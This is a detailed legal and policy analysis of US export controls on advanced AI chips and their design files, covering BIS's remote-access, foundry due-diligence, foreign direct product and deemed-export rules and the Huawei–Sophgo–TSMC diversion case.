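Operators that were already renting on this scale must obtain a license by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November; applying by then is not enough. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, so an operator will have to apply before it knows whether the agency will change the rule.

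### A second control, at half the computing power

BIS also interpreted the older § 744.23(a)(3) in the November rule. According to Holland & Knight, BIS said chips are "for an entity" in China when the entity buys them, directly or through others, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center. A primary user uses more than 50% of the total computing power.

The two controls apply to different data centers. The table assumes that the data center is outside the United States and that its only Chinese tenant is a single company.

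| H200s in the data center | Rented to the Chinese company | Over half (§ 744.23) | Over 12 million TPP (§ 744.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | No | Yes |

A small operator in Malaysia is thus more likely to break the older rule, and a large cloud company the newer one.

Nvidia appears to have built its sales policy around the older rule. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies. Following this policy alone would not keep Nvidia within the law. A customer that rented 4,000 of its 10,000 H200s to Alibaba would meet the policy, but it would be providing more than five times the threshold in § 744.24.

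### Whether BIS may do this

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS took the opposite position, advising that selling computing capacity is outside the EAR because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says cloud companies had based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

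The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now presents the November rule as a modest step. In its announcement, BIS said it was "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments, so that data centers in third countries could not be used to get around them.

WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS authority for all of this, though it doubts some parts more than others. BIS has a strong case for requiring a license to ship chips to a data center that will serve Chinese customers, since it has long controlled exports according to their end use and a physical item crosses a border here too. Its case is reasonable when an operator takes on a large Chinese tenant later, because that change of use counts as an in-country transfer.

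The 90-day deadline is much harder to defend. An operator that has rented 1,000 H200s to the same Chinese company since 2024 has not shipped or changed anything. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the license would lift or define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline. BIS may mean 12 million TPP.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority to regulate remote access to controlled items, in addition to exports, reexports and transfers, and to penalize violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill. By mid-November the Senate had not passed the legislation. If it does not do so before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

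The bill is awkward for BIS, which had argued for it. Critics can reasonably ask why the agency wanted a new power in January if it already had one. A court might not give this much weight, since Congress often legislates to remove doubt and a bill that never became law proves little about what an older law means. But the vote shows that nearly the whole House thought there was a gap to close.

### The dispute over the past

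BIS's reading of § 744.23(a)(3) has caused more anger than the new section, because BIS says the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to Chinese companies that receive the chips. In BIS's view, a supplier that sold servers in 2024 to a data center mostly rented by a Chinese company therefore broke the law, and BIS advises such suppliers to disclose those sales. National Law Review mocks BIS for claiming that a new rule had existed all along.

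The word "for" supports BIS's reading, because "to" would have been enough if the agency had meant only the company taking delivery. If a Chinese company orders servers through a Malaysian intermediary, the servers are clearly for the Chinese company. The wording gives BIS less support on renting. The phrase "for an entity" mentions neither computing capacity nor a 50% share, and a supplier that consulted BIS's advice on cloud services in 2024 would have concluded that renting was allowed.

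BIS's conduct also counts against this reading. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to cloud providers that train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses, Mondaq reported. If a license requirement already covered the largest cases, this was a roundabout way to discourage the practice. BIS could reply that its warning also applied to smaller tenants, but it would have been natural to mention the license requirement too.

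In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, paid $252 million over illegal exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the penalty was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. At that rate, a company that sold $100 million of servers to a data center like the one INF Tech used could be fined $200 million if INF Tech took more than half of the center's capacity. Voluntary disclosure usually reduces a penalty, but a company that discloses gives up much of its argument that it did nothing wrong.

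The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority only for the future, so it would not settle this. The Export Control Reform Act limits ordinary court challenges to BIS's rules, so a judge may not consider the question until a company contests a penalty. The company's best defense would probably be that it lacked fair notice.

### The 50% ownership rule

BIS has another rule with a 50% threshold, this one for company ownership rather than computing power. It extends the Entity List, BIS's main list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American items, to companies in which listed organizations own at least a 50% stake.

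Under this "Affiliates Rule", published on 30 September 2025, a foreign company falls under the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold 50% or more of it, directly or through other companies. The rule also applies to owners on BIS's list of military end users and to some under Treasury sanctions. Owners' stakes are added together, and National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of two listed owners with 30% and 20%, who together reach the threshold. Control without ownership, such as the right to appoint directors, does not trigger the rule.

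The rule was in force for six weeks. After talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping, BIS suspended it until 9 November 2026, and China suspended new restrictions on its exports of rare earths. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), BIS has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce also ends. Without another extension, the rule will then take effect again.

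Until then BIS applies its earlier standard, which Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) describes as "legally distinct". Under this standard, a listing covers the organization that BIS names but not a separate subsidiary. Exporters must still look into signs that the subsidiary will pass goods to its parent.

The ownership rule matters for the Singapore subsidiary only if its Shenzhen parent is on one of these lists. Even then, it would add little for the H200's layout, which already needs a license, but it would matter for ordinary items. Suppose the parent owns 60% of the subsidiary and is on the Entity List, under a listing that covers everything subject to the EAR. Today, Nvidia can send the subsidiary an unpublished H200 user manual, classified as EAR99, without a license, provided it has no reason to think the manual is meant for the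 parent. After 10 January, Nvidia would need a license to send it.

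## Sending a Chinese chip design to a foreign foundry

Suppose the Shenzhen company gives up on Nvidia's files and uses American software to design its own chip, as powerful as the H200. It then sends the finished layout file to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture. The EAR cover the transfer even though no American takes part in it and the file has never been in the United States.

### How a Chinese file comes under American law

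BIS has several foreign direct product rules, which extend the EAR to foreign-made items that depend on American tools. The one for advanced computing, § 734.9(h), dates from October 2022. The Shenzhen company has to answer three questions to find out whether this rule applies.

1. What is the file? The chip exceeds the 3A090 thresholds, so its layout is 3E001 technology, just as the H200's layout is.
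2. What produced it? The file has to be the "direct product" of American software or technology in one of the entries that § 734.9(h) lists, meaning the immediate result of using it. The list includes 3D991, the entry for ordinary chip design tools. The company may therefore have bought its tools without a license and still have produced a file that is subject to the EAR.
3. Who developed it, and for what purpose? The rule covers technology for producing a mask, wafer or die if the developer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

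The layout meets all three conditions, so it is subject to the EAR. Whether the company needs a license to send it abroad depends on § 742.6(a)(6)(ii). That paragraph requires a license when a company from China or another D:5 country sends abroad 3E001 technology that it developed with software subject to the EAR, for the production of 3A090 chips or servers containing them. The layout probably counts as "production" technology because a foundry makes its masks from it, even though the EAR's definition of "development" includes layouts.

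In the eCFR text, the paragraph covers every destination except those in Country Groups A:5 and A:6. Taiwan is in A:6, so the Shenzhen company can send its layout to TSMC without a license. The original 2022 BIS control had no such exclusion.

| Foundry location | Examples | Country group | License to send the layout from China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC | A:6 | No |
| South Korea, Japan | Samsung, Rapidus | A:5 | No |
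| Ireland, Israel | Intel | A:5, A:6 | No |
| United States | Intel, TSMC's Arizona plant | Not applicable | No, because the EAR do not regulate imports |
| Singapore | GlobalFoundries, UMC | A:6 | Yes, under a different paragraph |
| Malaysia | SilTerra | None | Yes |
| Russia | Mikron | D:5 | Yes |

Section 742.6(a)(6)(ii) does not apply to Singapore because Singapore is in Country Group A:6. But in November BIS named Singapore in the next paragraph, (a)(6)(iii), which covers 3E001 technology from any source.

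The foundries in the last three rows use older processes that could not produce anything close to an H200. Every foundry outside China that could make the chip is in a place where the file can be sent freely. The paragraph might matter more if a country such as Vietnam or Saudi Arabia built an advanced factory.

The paragraph also applies only to files that leave from Macau or a D:5 country. If the Shenzhen company's engineers in Munich drew the layout and sent it to Taiwan, the paragraph would not apply because the export would not originate in China.

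### Getting the chip out of the foundry

BIS probably felt able to exclude allied countries because it can stop the finished chip when the foundry ships it. The chip is also a foreign direct product. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip* explains that TSMC's Taiwanese factories come under US export controls because their equipment uses American technology. The same is true of practically every advanced chip factory. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h), so a foreign-made 3A090 chip is subject to the EAR wherever the foundry sends it.

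TSMC may manufacture the Shenzhen company's chip, but it needs a license to deliver the chip to the company. BIS would review an application to ship to China under a presumption of denial. The January 2026 relaxation of the rules would not apply, because it covers only exports from the United States. Delivery to a warehouse in Germany would also need a license, because of the headquarters test.

Some Chinese designers face restrictions on less powerful chips too. In October 2023 BIS put two of them and their subsidiaries, 13 organizations in all, on the Entity List with a "footnote 4" designation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a foundry needs a license to send chips to any of the 13, or to anyone acting for them. Huawei has been under a similar restriction since 2020.

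All of this depends on the foundry knowing what it is making and for whom. A chip layout contains billions of shapes, but it isn't labeled with the chip's total processing performance (TPP). TSMC had mostly relied on what the designer told it about the chip's performance and real customer.

### Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC

In the fall of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, according to Claims Journal (2025). Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* reported that the die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip*, citing two unnamed people, reported that Huawei, which could no longer order from TSMC, likely gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them on to the foundry.

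TechInsights has strong evidence of where the die came from, because a laboratory can identify a foundry's process under a microscope. The evidence that Huawei planned the arrangement comes from anonymous sources, and Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. But it would be hard to explain how an identical die reached Huawei's processor by accident.

TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. By then TSMC had made nearly 3 million of the dies, TelecomLead reports. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so 3 million would be enough for about 1.5 million processors, well above the 879,000 American chips in the released license records.

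The dies were still appearing in Huawei's chips a year later. According to a December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), TechInsights had found critical parts from TSMC and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. Huawei had presumably built up a stock.

TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the investigation. This may not protect it, because civil penalties under the EAR do not generally depend on intent. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the company could pay $1 billion or more to settle. Since the maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, a fine that large requires sales of at least $500 million. For 3 million dies, that is about $170 each, a plausible price for a large die made in a 7-nanometer process.

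BIS often settles for less than the maximum:

| Company | Sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Bosch (2026) | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

The Seagate and Bosch cases both involved sales to Huawei, and Bosch is a German company (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). Applied Materials sent chipmaking machines through its South Korean subsidiary to a Chinese customer on the Entity List (Evertiq, 2026, *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China*). At these rates, TSMC would pay between $136 million and $1 billion on sales of $500 million. A $1 billion fine would be rare, but the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay that much in a 2018 settlement with BIS.

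No fine against TSMC appears to have become public by early December 2026. BIS normally begins with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and calculates the fine, and the company then has 30 days to respond. As of April 2025, BIS had not yet sent TSMC one, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The House committee's December letter praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", which may refer to steps short of a fine. Jeffrey Kessler called the affair "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing in February 2025, and he has run BIS for most of the time since.

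### January 2025: presuming the worst about advanced chips

BIS responded with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It took effect on 16 January 2025 and applies to foundries and to the specialist companies that package and test finished dies. (The industry calls these packagers OSATs, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test".)

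The rule required foundries and packagers to presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer or newer process is a 3A090.a chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) adds that they must also presume that the designer made or marketed it for data centers. That second presumption prevents the foundry from using the license exceptions for gaming chips.

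Most chips from these processes go into phones, cars and televisions, so BIS needed ways to rebut the presumption. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists the three original ones:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized" by the US government, and attests that the chip is below the thresholds.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests to what the finished chip contains.
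- A packager on a list that BIS keeps does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

Foundries and packagers attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS lets the foundry estimate the number by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. The foundry knows both figures without asking the designer, but it cannot easily check a claim about the chip's total processing performance (TPP).

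TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a die with 30 billion transistors measures about 330 square millimeters. Phone processors are much smaller than that, and Huawei's Ascend dies are larger. If the rule had been in force earlier, TSMC would have had to treat Sophgo's dies as 3A090.a chips regardless of what Sophgo said about them.

The count has to cover the whole package because a designer could otherwise split a large processor into several small dies and join them afterwards. The choice of packager matters for the same reason, since a foundry that ships bare dies to a packager in China can't know how many of them will end up in one package.

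The transistor count is only a rough substitute for the TPP and performance density thresholds. One-fifth of an H200, sold as a separate chip, would have about 16 billion transistors, or somewhat more by BIS's method, and would pass the transistor test. But its TPP would be about 3,170 and its performance density 19.4, which puts it in 3A090.a. A foundry that knew those figures would still need a license to ship the chip to China, but a dishonest designer would not supply them.

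### Approved and authorized designers

A designer applies to a government committee to become approved. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the committee considers the company's compliance record, its ability to prevent misuse of computing resources, and its relationships with American and foreign companies.

Authorized status was a temporary measure for designers from places friendly to the US while they applied for approval. According to Holland & Knight, only designers headquartered in Country Groups A:1 or A:5 or in Taiwan can have it. It was due to end on 13 April 2026. Days before that, BIS (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026 and said that applicants may count as authorized for 180 days after that. If the 180 days run from the deadline, they end in late June 2027.

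### Eighteen months of doubt

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also weakened the foundry rule, apparently without meaning to. The foundry rule only classifies chips. A separate provision determines whether a chip presumed to be 3A090.a needs a license for its destination, and the foundry rule cited the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. A foundry could therefore conclude that the presumption had no effect outside the countries covered by the 2023 controls. Alper reported for Reuters that the announcement left companies unsure whether BIS was enforcing the foundry rule.

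Members of Congress from both parties pressed BIS to settle the question. In June 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, wrote to Kessler about foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies ordering custom chips from foundries. In the letter, quoted by the Miami Herald, they argued that controls such orders can get around "offer no meaningful protection to American national security". In July Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the loophole "remains open today" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In August John Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that the rule was in effect and requested a briefing by the end of the month on whether BIS had found any diversion (Moolenaar, 2026).

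BIS's guidance of 31 May had confirmed that chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed a license. But it didn't help a foundry whose customer hid its Chinese ownership, which the presumption was meant to address.

### What the Remote Access Rule changed

The November rule dealt with the gap partly by adding a license requirement to § 744.23 that does not depend on the destination. According to National Law Review, sending an advanced-node 3A090.a chip anywhere now requires a license if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. The foundry rule therefore no longer relies on the worldwide requirement that BIS has abolished.

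BIS also stopped letting foundries and packagers use the transistor-count attestations for some designers. This applies to designers that are located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five countries BIS added in November, and to designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. These designers must themselves be approved or authorized.

| Designer | Can it be authorized? | Can the foundry rely on the transistor count? |
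|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | Yes |
| German, with a Chinese parent | No | No |
| Taiwanese | Yes | Yes |
| Philippine | No | Yes |
| Israeli | No | No |
| Malaysian | No | No |
| Chinese | No | No |

The rules hurt Israel more than any other friendly country. Israel is in Country Group D:4 because of its missile program, so its designers can't use the attestations. It is also outside A:1 and A:5, so they can't become authorized designers. An Israeli startup with an ordinary 5-nanometer networking chip therefore needs individual approval before TSMC can treat the chip as uncontrolled. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for such companies.

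A German designer faces fewer obstacles, provided it applies by 31 December. If it misses the deadline and its chip has 50 billion transistors, which is too many for an attestation, TSMC would have to presume that the chip is a 3A090.a chip and get a license to deliver it to the designer in Germany.

The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC put several shipments on hold, for Chinese and other designers, while it checked their compliance with the new rule. TSMC has not confirmed this. Nikkei's source said the rule reaches far beyond data-center chips, to phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. But The Vanguard USA describes the amended presumption as applying only to chips that meet transistor-count criteria, which would exempt most phone processors if the 30 billion limit still applies. Phone-chip designers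 in Southeast Asia have a lot of money at stake in which description is right, and BIS could easily clarify the rule.

South Korean companies have a similar worry. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the cut to the approved-packager route could hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers, which had used the route to quickly process orders from third-country designers. According to the article, the cut is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through shell companies abroad.

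### Whether BIS can police a file leaving China

BIS has almost no way to detect a Chinese company sending a chip layout file to a foreign foundry. The file travels over an encrypted connection and does not pass through customs, and American investigators cannot search the sender's office. The company that would have to apply for the license is also the one BIS wants to stop. In the Sophgo case, an honest application would have revealed the scheme. Chinese law may also discourage applying, because Beijing has rules against complying with foreign sanctions that it considers unjustified.

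The control is even harder to take seriously when the file stays in China, because BIS can hardly expect Chinese companies to apply for a license. Section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) covers transfers within D:5 countries, so on its face the Shenzhen company would need a US license to send its own layout to SMIC, China's leading foundry.

Defenders of the control can reply that it works through the people who receive the file. The EAR prohibit anyone from knowingly using an item that someone else exported illegally, so a Malaysian foundry that knowingly accepted an unlicensed layout would also be breaking the law, and it needs American equipment and spare parts. BIS gave foundries some help in its October 2023 rule, which confirmed that companies could use a model certificate, in which a supplier states whether an item is subject to the EAR, for all the foreign direct product rules. The rule also added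 warning signs for recognizing direct products. But a certificate is reliable only if the company signing it is honest, and Sophgo would presumably have signed one.

Companies commenting on the 2022 rule warned that few people could understand it and that others would "over-comply" by stopping lawful trade. BIS replied that the rules were not so complex, but agreed to simplify some of them. If Nikkei's report is right, the shipments TSMC held in November suggest that the commenters were at least partly right.

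Controlling the chip is much more practical than controlling the design file. Only a few companies outside China can make an H200-class processor, all of them depend on American equipment, and a laboratory can examine their chips years later. A company that switched to purely Chinese design tools would take its file outside § 742.6(a)(6)(ii), but the chip would still be subject to the EAR because the foundry uses American equipment.

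In the Sophgo case, a private laboratory found the problem only after TSMC had made most or all of the dies. The presumption is meant to stop similar orders before production, and it probably would have stopped Sophgo's. It would be less effective against a front company with a real office in Munich, a German owner on paper and a modest first order. Such a company could apply for approval by 31 December and count as authorized for months while the committee reviewed it.

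## Sharing it with a foreign engineer inside the United States

Suppose Nvidia hires an engineer from Shenzhen to work in California on a visa. Nvidia would need a license to email the H200's architecture specification, circuit code or layout to Shenzhen, and BIS would presumptively deny the application. But the engineer can read all three in California without a license, because BIS exempts this kind of release from the regional stability control.

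### What makes it an export

A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) defined "release", "foreign person" and related terms in the EAR as part of a wider reform of export controls. A release happens when someone learns the technology by inspecting an item or through speech or writing, so explaining it to a foreign engineer at a whiteboard is a release, just as showing her the file is. Giving her the password to a folder she never opens is not. Compiled programs are not covered either, so she could run the H200's test program without a release, but reading its source code would be one.

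US citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons. If the engineer gets a green card, her Chinese passport no longer matters for this purpose.

For everyone else, BIS uses the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who grew up in Shenzhen and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's rules for weapons are stricter and count every citizenship a person holds or has held.

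The same idea applies abroad, where the EAR call it a deemed reexport. If a Chinese citizen who works for TSMC in Taiwan opens the H200's layout, TSMC has made a deemed reexport to China.

### One sentence in § 742.6

Since 3E001 technology needs a license for China, Nvidia would ordinarily need one to share it with the engineer too. Paragraph (a)(6)(iv) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 742.6 Regional stability* removes that requirement. As of June 2026, it provides that the license requirements in paragraphs (i) through (iii) "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports". Those paragraphs contain all the regional stability requirements for AI chips and the files behind them, including those for high-bandwidth memory.

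The exemption has no conditions. Nvidia does not have to report the engineer to BIS, and she could be a contractor or an intern. BIS wrote a narrower exemption into its short-lived control on the weights of advanced AI models. That exemption covered only permanent regular employees whose employer, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered in one of a list of favored countries.

The exemption covers releases to people, so it doesn't cover taking the file across a border. If the engineer opens the layout while visiting her parents in Shenzhen, she has exported it to China. An American colleague who opened it there would also have exported it.

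Suppose the Shenzhen chip designer sets up a San Jose subsidiary incorporated in California. The subsidiary is not a foreign person, so Nvidia could give it the H200's layout without exporting anything, and the subsidiary's Chinese engineers could read the file under the exemption. The first step that needs a license is sending the file to the parent. As with the German subsidiary, the legal barrier for Nvidia is the EAR's rule against going ahead with a transfer when a company knows that a violation will follow.

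### After November 2026

The exemption very probably survived the November rule. BIS does not mention deemed exports in its fairly long summary of the rule's changes, and Holland & Knight does not include them in its list of significant changes.

BIS also put the new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in paragraph (iii), which the exemption covers. So if BIS did not change paragraph (iv), a Malaysian engineer in California needs no license to see the H200's files, even though Nvidia may now need one to send them to a firm in Malaysia. An employer can check the current text to see whether paragraph (iv) changed.

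### Who still needs a license

The exemption lifts only regional stability requirements, and some of the files in an AI chip company carry others.

Nvidia almost certainly needs a license before an Iranian citizen hired from an American university opens the files that the Chinese engineer can read freely. The anti-terrorism control also applies to 3E001, and paragraph (iv) does not mention that control. Nvidia does not need a license if the Iranian engineer has a green card or has since become a Canadian citizen.

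National security controls can cover many more people, because they apply to technology for .z items for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The usual eight-chip H200 server is probably a 4A003.z item, so a server maker in Texas might need a license, or an exception, to show its design to an engineer from China, India or Germany. There is no obvious reason to let a Chinese engineer study the processor but not the computer around it. The exemption was evidently written for the regional stability controls, and BIS added the national security controls to .z items later, in April 2024.

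The table assumes that the employer hired the engineer in 2026 and that no license exception applies.

| What the engineer opens | Chinese citizen | Japanese citizen | Iranian citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 layout or circuit code | No license | No license | License |
| Design of an eight-chip H200 server | License | License | License |
| Technology for making EUV masks | License | No license | License |
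| Recipe for gate-all-around transistors | License | No license | License |

The last two rows come from a rule of September 2024, in which BIS took a different approach to foreign engineers.

### Gate-all-around transistors

A transistor is a switch, and its gate is the part that turns the current on and off. The H200 uses "fin" transistors, in which the gate touches three sides of the channel that carries the current. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage and lets manufacturers make the transistors smaller. TSMC's 2-nanometer process uses this design.

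The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) created entry 3E905 for technology to develop or produce chips with gate-all-around transistors, effective 6 September 2024. The entry carries national security and regional stability controls, which apply worldwide, and anti-terrorism controls. BIS presumes it will approve license applications for the Wassenaar countries in Country Group A:1 and deny those for Country Groups D:1 and D:5. It decides other applications case by case.

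BIS exempted deemed exports to citizens of most countries, but not to citizens of countries in Groups D:1 or D:5, which include China, Russia and Vietnam. An employer therefore needs a license before showing 3E905 technology to a newly hired Chinese engineer. BIS treats the release as an export to China, so it would probably review the application with a presumption of denial.

Under a general license, a standing permission from BIS, engineers from D:1 and D:5 countries can go on working with the technology, including later versions of it, if their company employed them by 6 September 2024. This covers contractors and people the company had only just hired by that date. The engineers must not be on any of BIS's restricted lists, and the employer must report on the releases every year.

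The text is less clear about an engineer who has changed jobs since. It covers people "already employed by entities" on that date and does not explicitly require them to still work for the same employer. A company that hires such a person from a competitor would take a risk by relying on the general license without asking BIS.

The rule treated masks for EUV lithography slightly differently. A company can show the technology for making them to a Chinese engineer it already employed on that date, without a license or an annual report. In explaining the rule, BIS referred to staff who "already have access" to the technology, but the regulation requires only that they were already employed. This matters for the H200 if BIS considers the chip's mask data to be mask technology, which is doubtful.

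The H200's files fall outside 3E905 because the chip has fin transistors. Once Nvidia moves its data-center chips to gate-all-around processes, the 2024 rule will begin to affect the people who design them. The General Technology Note would limit the effect, since circuit code describes logic and is largely independent of the type of transistor. A layout is more likely to be controlled because it contains the shapes of the transistors. Nvidia might have Chinese engineers who are allowed to write the code for a tensor core but not to open the finished layout of the chip.

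### Why BIS spares the engineers

BIS's main reason is that American chip companies depend on foreign engineers. In its chip controls, it generally aimed to avoid undercutting "U.S. technology leadership" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). In the 2024 rule, it said that companies working on gate-all-around transistors struggled to hire and keep foreign specialists. It added that chip technology is usually a trade secret, so its owner has a strong incentive to protect it by limiting access, vetting staff and requiring confidentiality agreements.

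The second reason is sound, but it does not explain where BIS drew the line in 2024. A Chinese engineer hired in 2026 goes through the same vetting and signs the same agreement as one hired in 2023. BIS probably treats them differently because the earlier hire already knows the technology, so refusing a license would do little to protect it and would disrupt the company's work.

BIS went further for quantum computing in the same rule. It gave employers a general license for all staff from D:1 and D:5 countries, including future hires, because it expected individual licensing to be "devastating" to progress in the field. Temporary residents earn more than half of American degrees related to quantum technology. Employers must file an annual report here too, and must tell BIS within 30 days when one of these employees leaves.

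In 2024, BIS required nothing for a new Chinese employee to work with AI chip designs, a report for quantum technology and an individual license for the newest transistors. This order is hard to justify by military importance alone, given how much BIS has said about the military uses of AI chips. Manufacturing recipes would help Chinese industry more than chip designs would, which is a reason for stricter rules on recipes, but that does not explain why BIS should get a report about quantum engineers and not about engineers who work on the H200.

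### How many people this affects

The Chinese share of the workforce is large, but it is hard to estimate how many people depend on the exemption. Will Hunt and Remco Zwetsloot, then at Georgetown University, estimated in *The Chipmakers* (2020) that about 40% of highly skilled semiconductor workers in the United States came from abroad, with India the largest source and China the second. Many of them now have citizenship or green cards, so the deemed export rules do not apply to them. Indian citizens still on visas are also exempt from the 3E905 requirement.

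License statistics would not help much, since companies do not file applications for exempt releases. BIS does not seem to have had good numbers for quantum technology either. In 2024 it asked companies roughly how many people would need licenses if it ended the general license, what share of the workforce they made up, and whether many came from particular countries.

### Whether to close the exemption

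When BIS widened the chip controls in October 2023, it invited comments until 18 December on applying them to deemed exports and reexports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The exemption was still in the regulations in June 2026, so BIS either found the objections persuasive or never reached a decision.

The argument for closing this gap is that an engineer is free to go home, and nobody can take back what she has learned, just as nobody can take back a design file sent to Shenzhen. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. The 2022 ban on helping advanced Chinese chip factories would not apply to her after she left, because it covers "US persons", and a Chinese citizen without a green card is one only while in the United States. She would still break the law if she revealed Nvidia's secret design to a new employer in Shenzhen, but BIS would be very unlikely to find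 out.

Still, reading a file gives an engineer much less than having a copy would. No one can memorize the positions of 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia's servers can record who opens a file and who tries to download it. She would take home mostly skills, many of which she could have learned at a university or at Huawei.

Theft is the more serious danger, and licensing would probably do little about it. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019 and began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centers in 2022. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. BIS would have had to decide on a license when he was hired or changed projects, and there may have been nothing suspicious to find then. Google was in a better position to catch him because he copied the files on its network. A license could at least have required closer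 monitoring.

Much depends on whether BIS could identify risky engineers better than their employers can. It has intelligence reports that Nvidia lacks. But if it applied its usual presumption of denial for China, it wouldn't be distinguishing risky engineers from others, and the companies would lose nearly all their new Chinese recruits. Some of those recruits would go to work for the Chinese chip designers the controls are meant to hold back.

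Requiring companies to report each year which foreign engineers see this technology, as they do for quantum technology, looks like the better first step. It would cost companies relatively little, because employers applying for the most common skilled-worker visa must already certify whether they need an export license for the technology the worker will see. The reports would also give BIS the names it needs to object to particular engineers, and show how many people a stricter rule would affect.

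## Sending it to Iran, North Korea, Syria or Cuba: the anti-terrorism control

The anti-terrorism control that keeps an Iranian engineer in California from opening the H200's layout also applies if Nvidia sends the layout to Iran. This changes little for the H200's files, because BIS lists Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba in Country Group D:5, and the regional stability rules already require a license for those countries. The control matters more for weaker chips, whose technology an American company can often send to China without a license but not to Iran.

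### A column with nothing in it

The license tables of 3D001, 3E001, 4D090 and 4E001 all include the line "AT applies to entire entry", followed by "AT Column 1". The anti-terrorism (AT) control therefore covers all the software or technology in each entry, whatever product it is for. The other reasons for control are narrower. In the August 2026 eCFR, the other six lines of the 3D001 table each cover only some of the software, such as software for 3A090.b chips or for high-bandwidth memory.

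"AT Column 1" refers to a column in BIS's *Commerce Country Chart*, where an X normally means that a country needs a license. No country has an X in this column. Sudan was the last to have one, which BIS deleted in January 2021 after the State Department took Sudan off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Venezuela has an X in each of the 14 columns for other reasons for control, more than any other country, but none in the two anti-terrorism columns.

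In four rows, a sentence referring the exporter elsewhere replaces the marks. Someone who looked only for an X would wrongly conclude that the control requires no license for any country.

| Country | Anti-terrorism section | Embargo section |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | § 742.8 | § 746.7 |
| North Korea | § 742.19 | § 746.4 |
| Syria | § 742.9 | § 746.9 |
| Cuba | None | § 746.2 |

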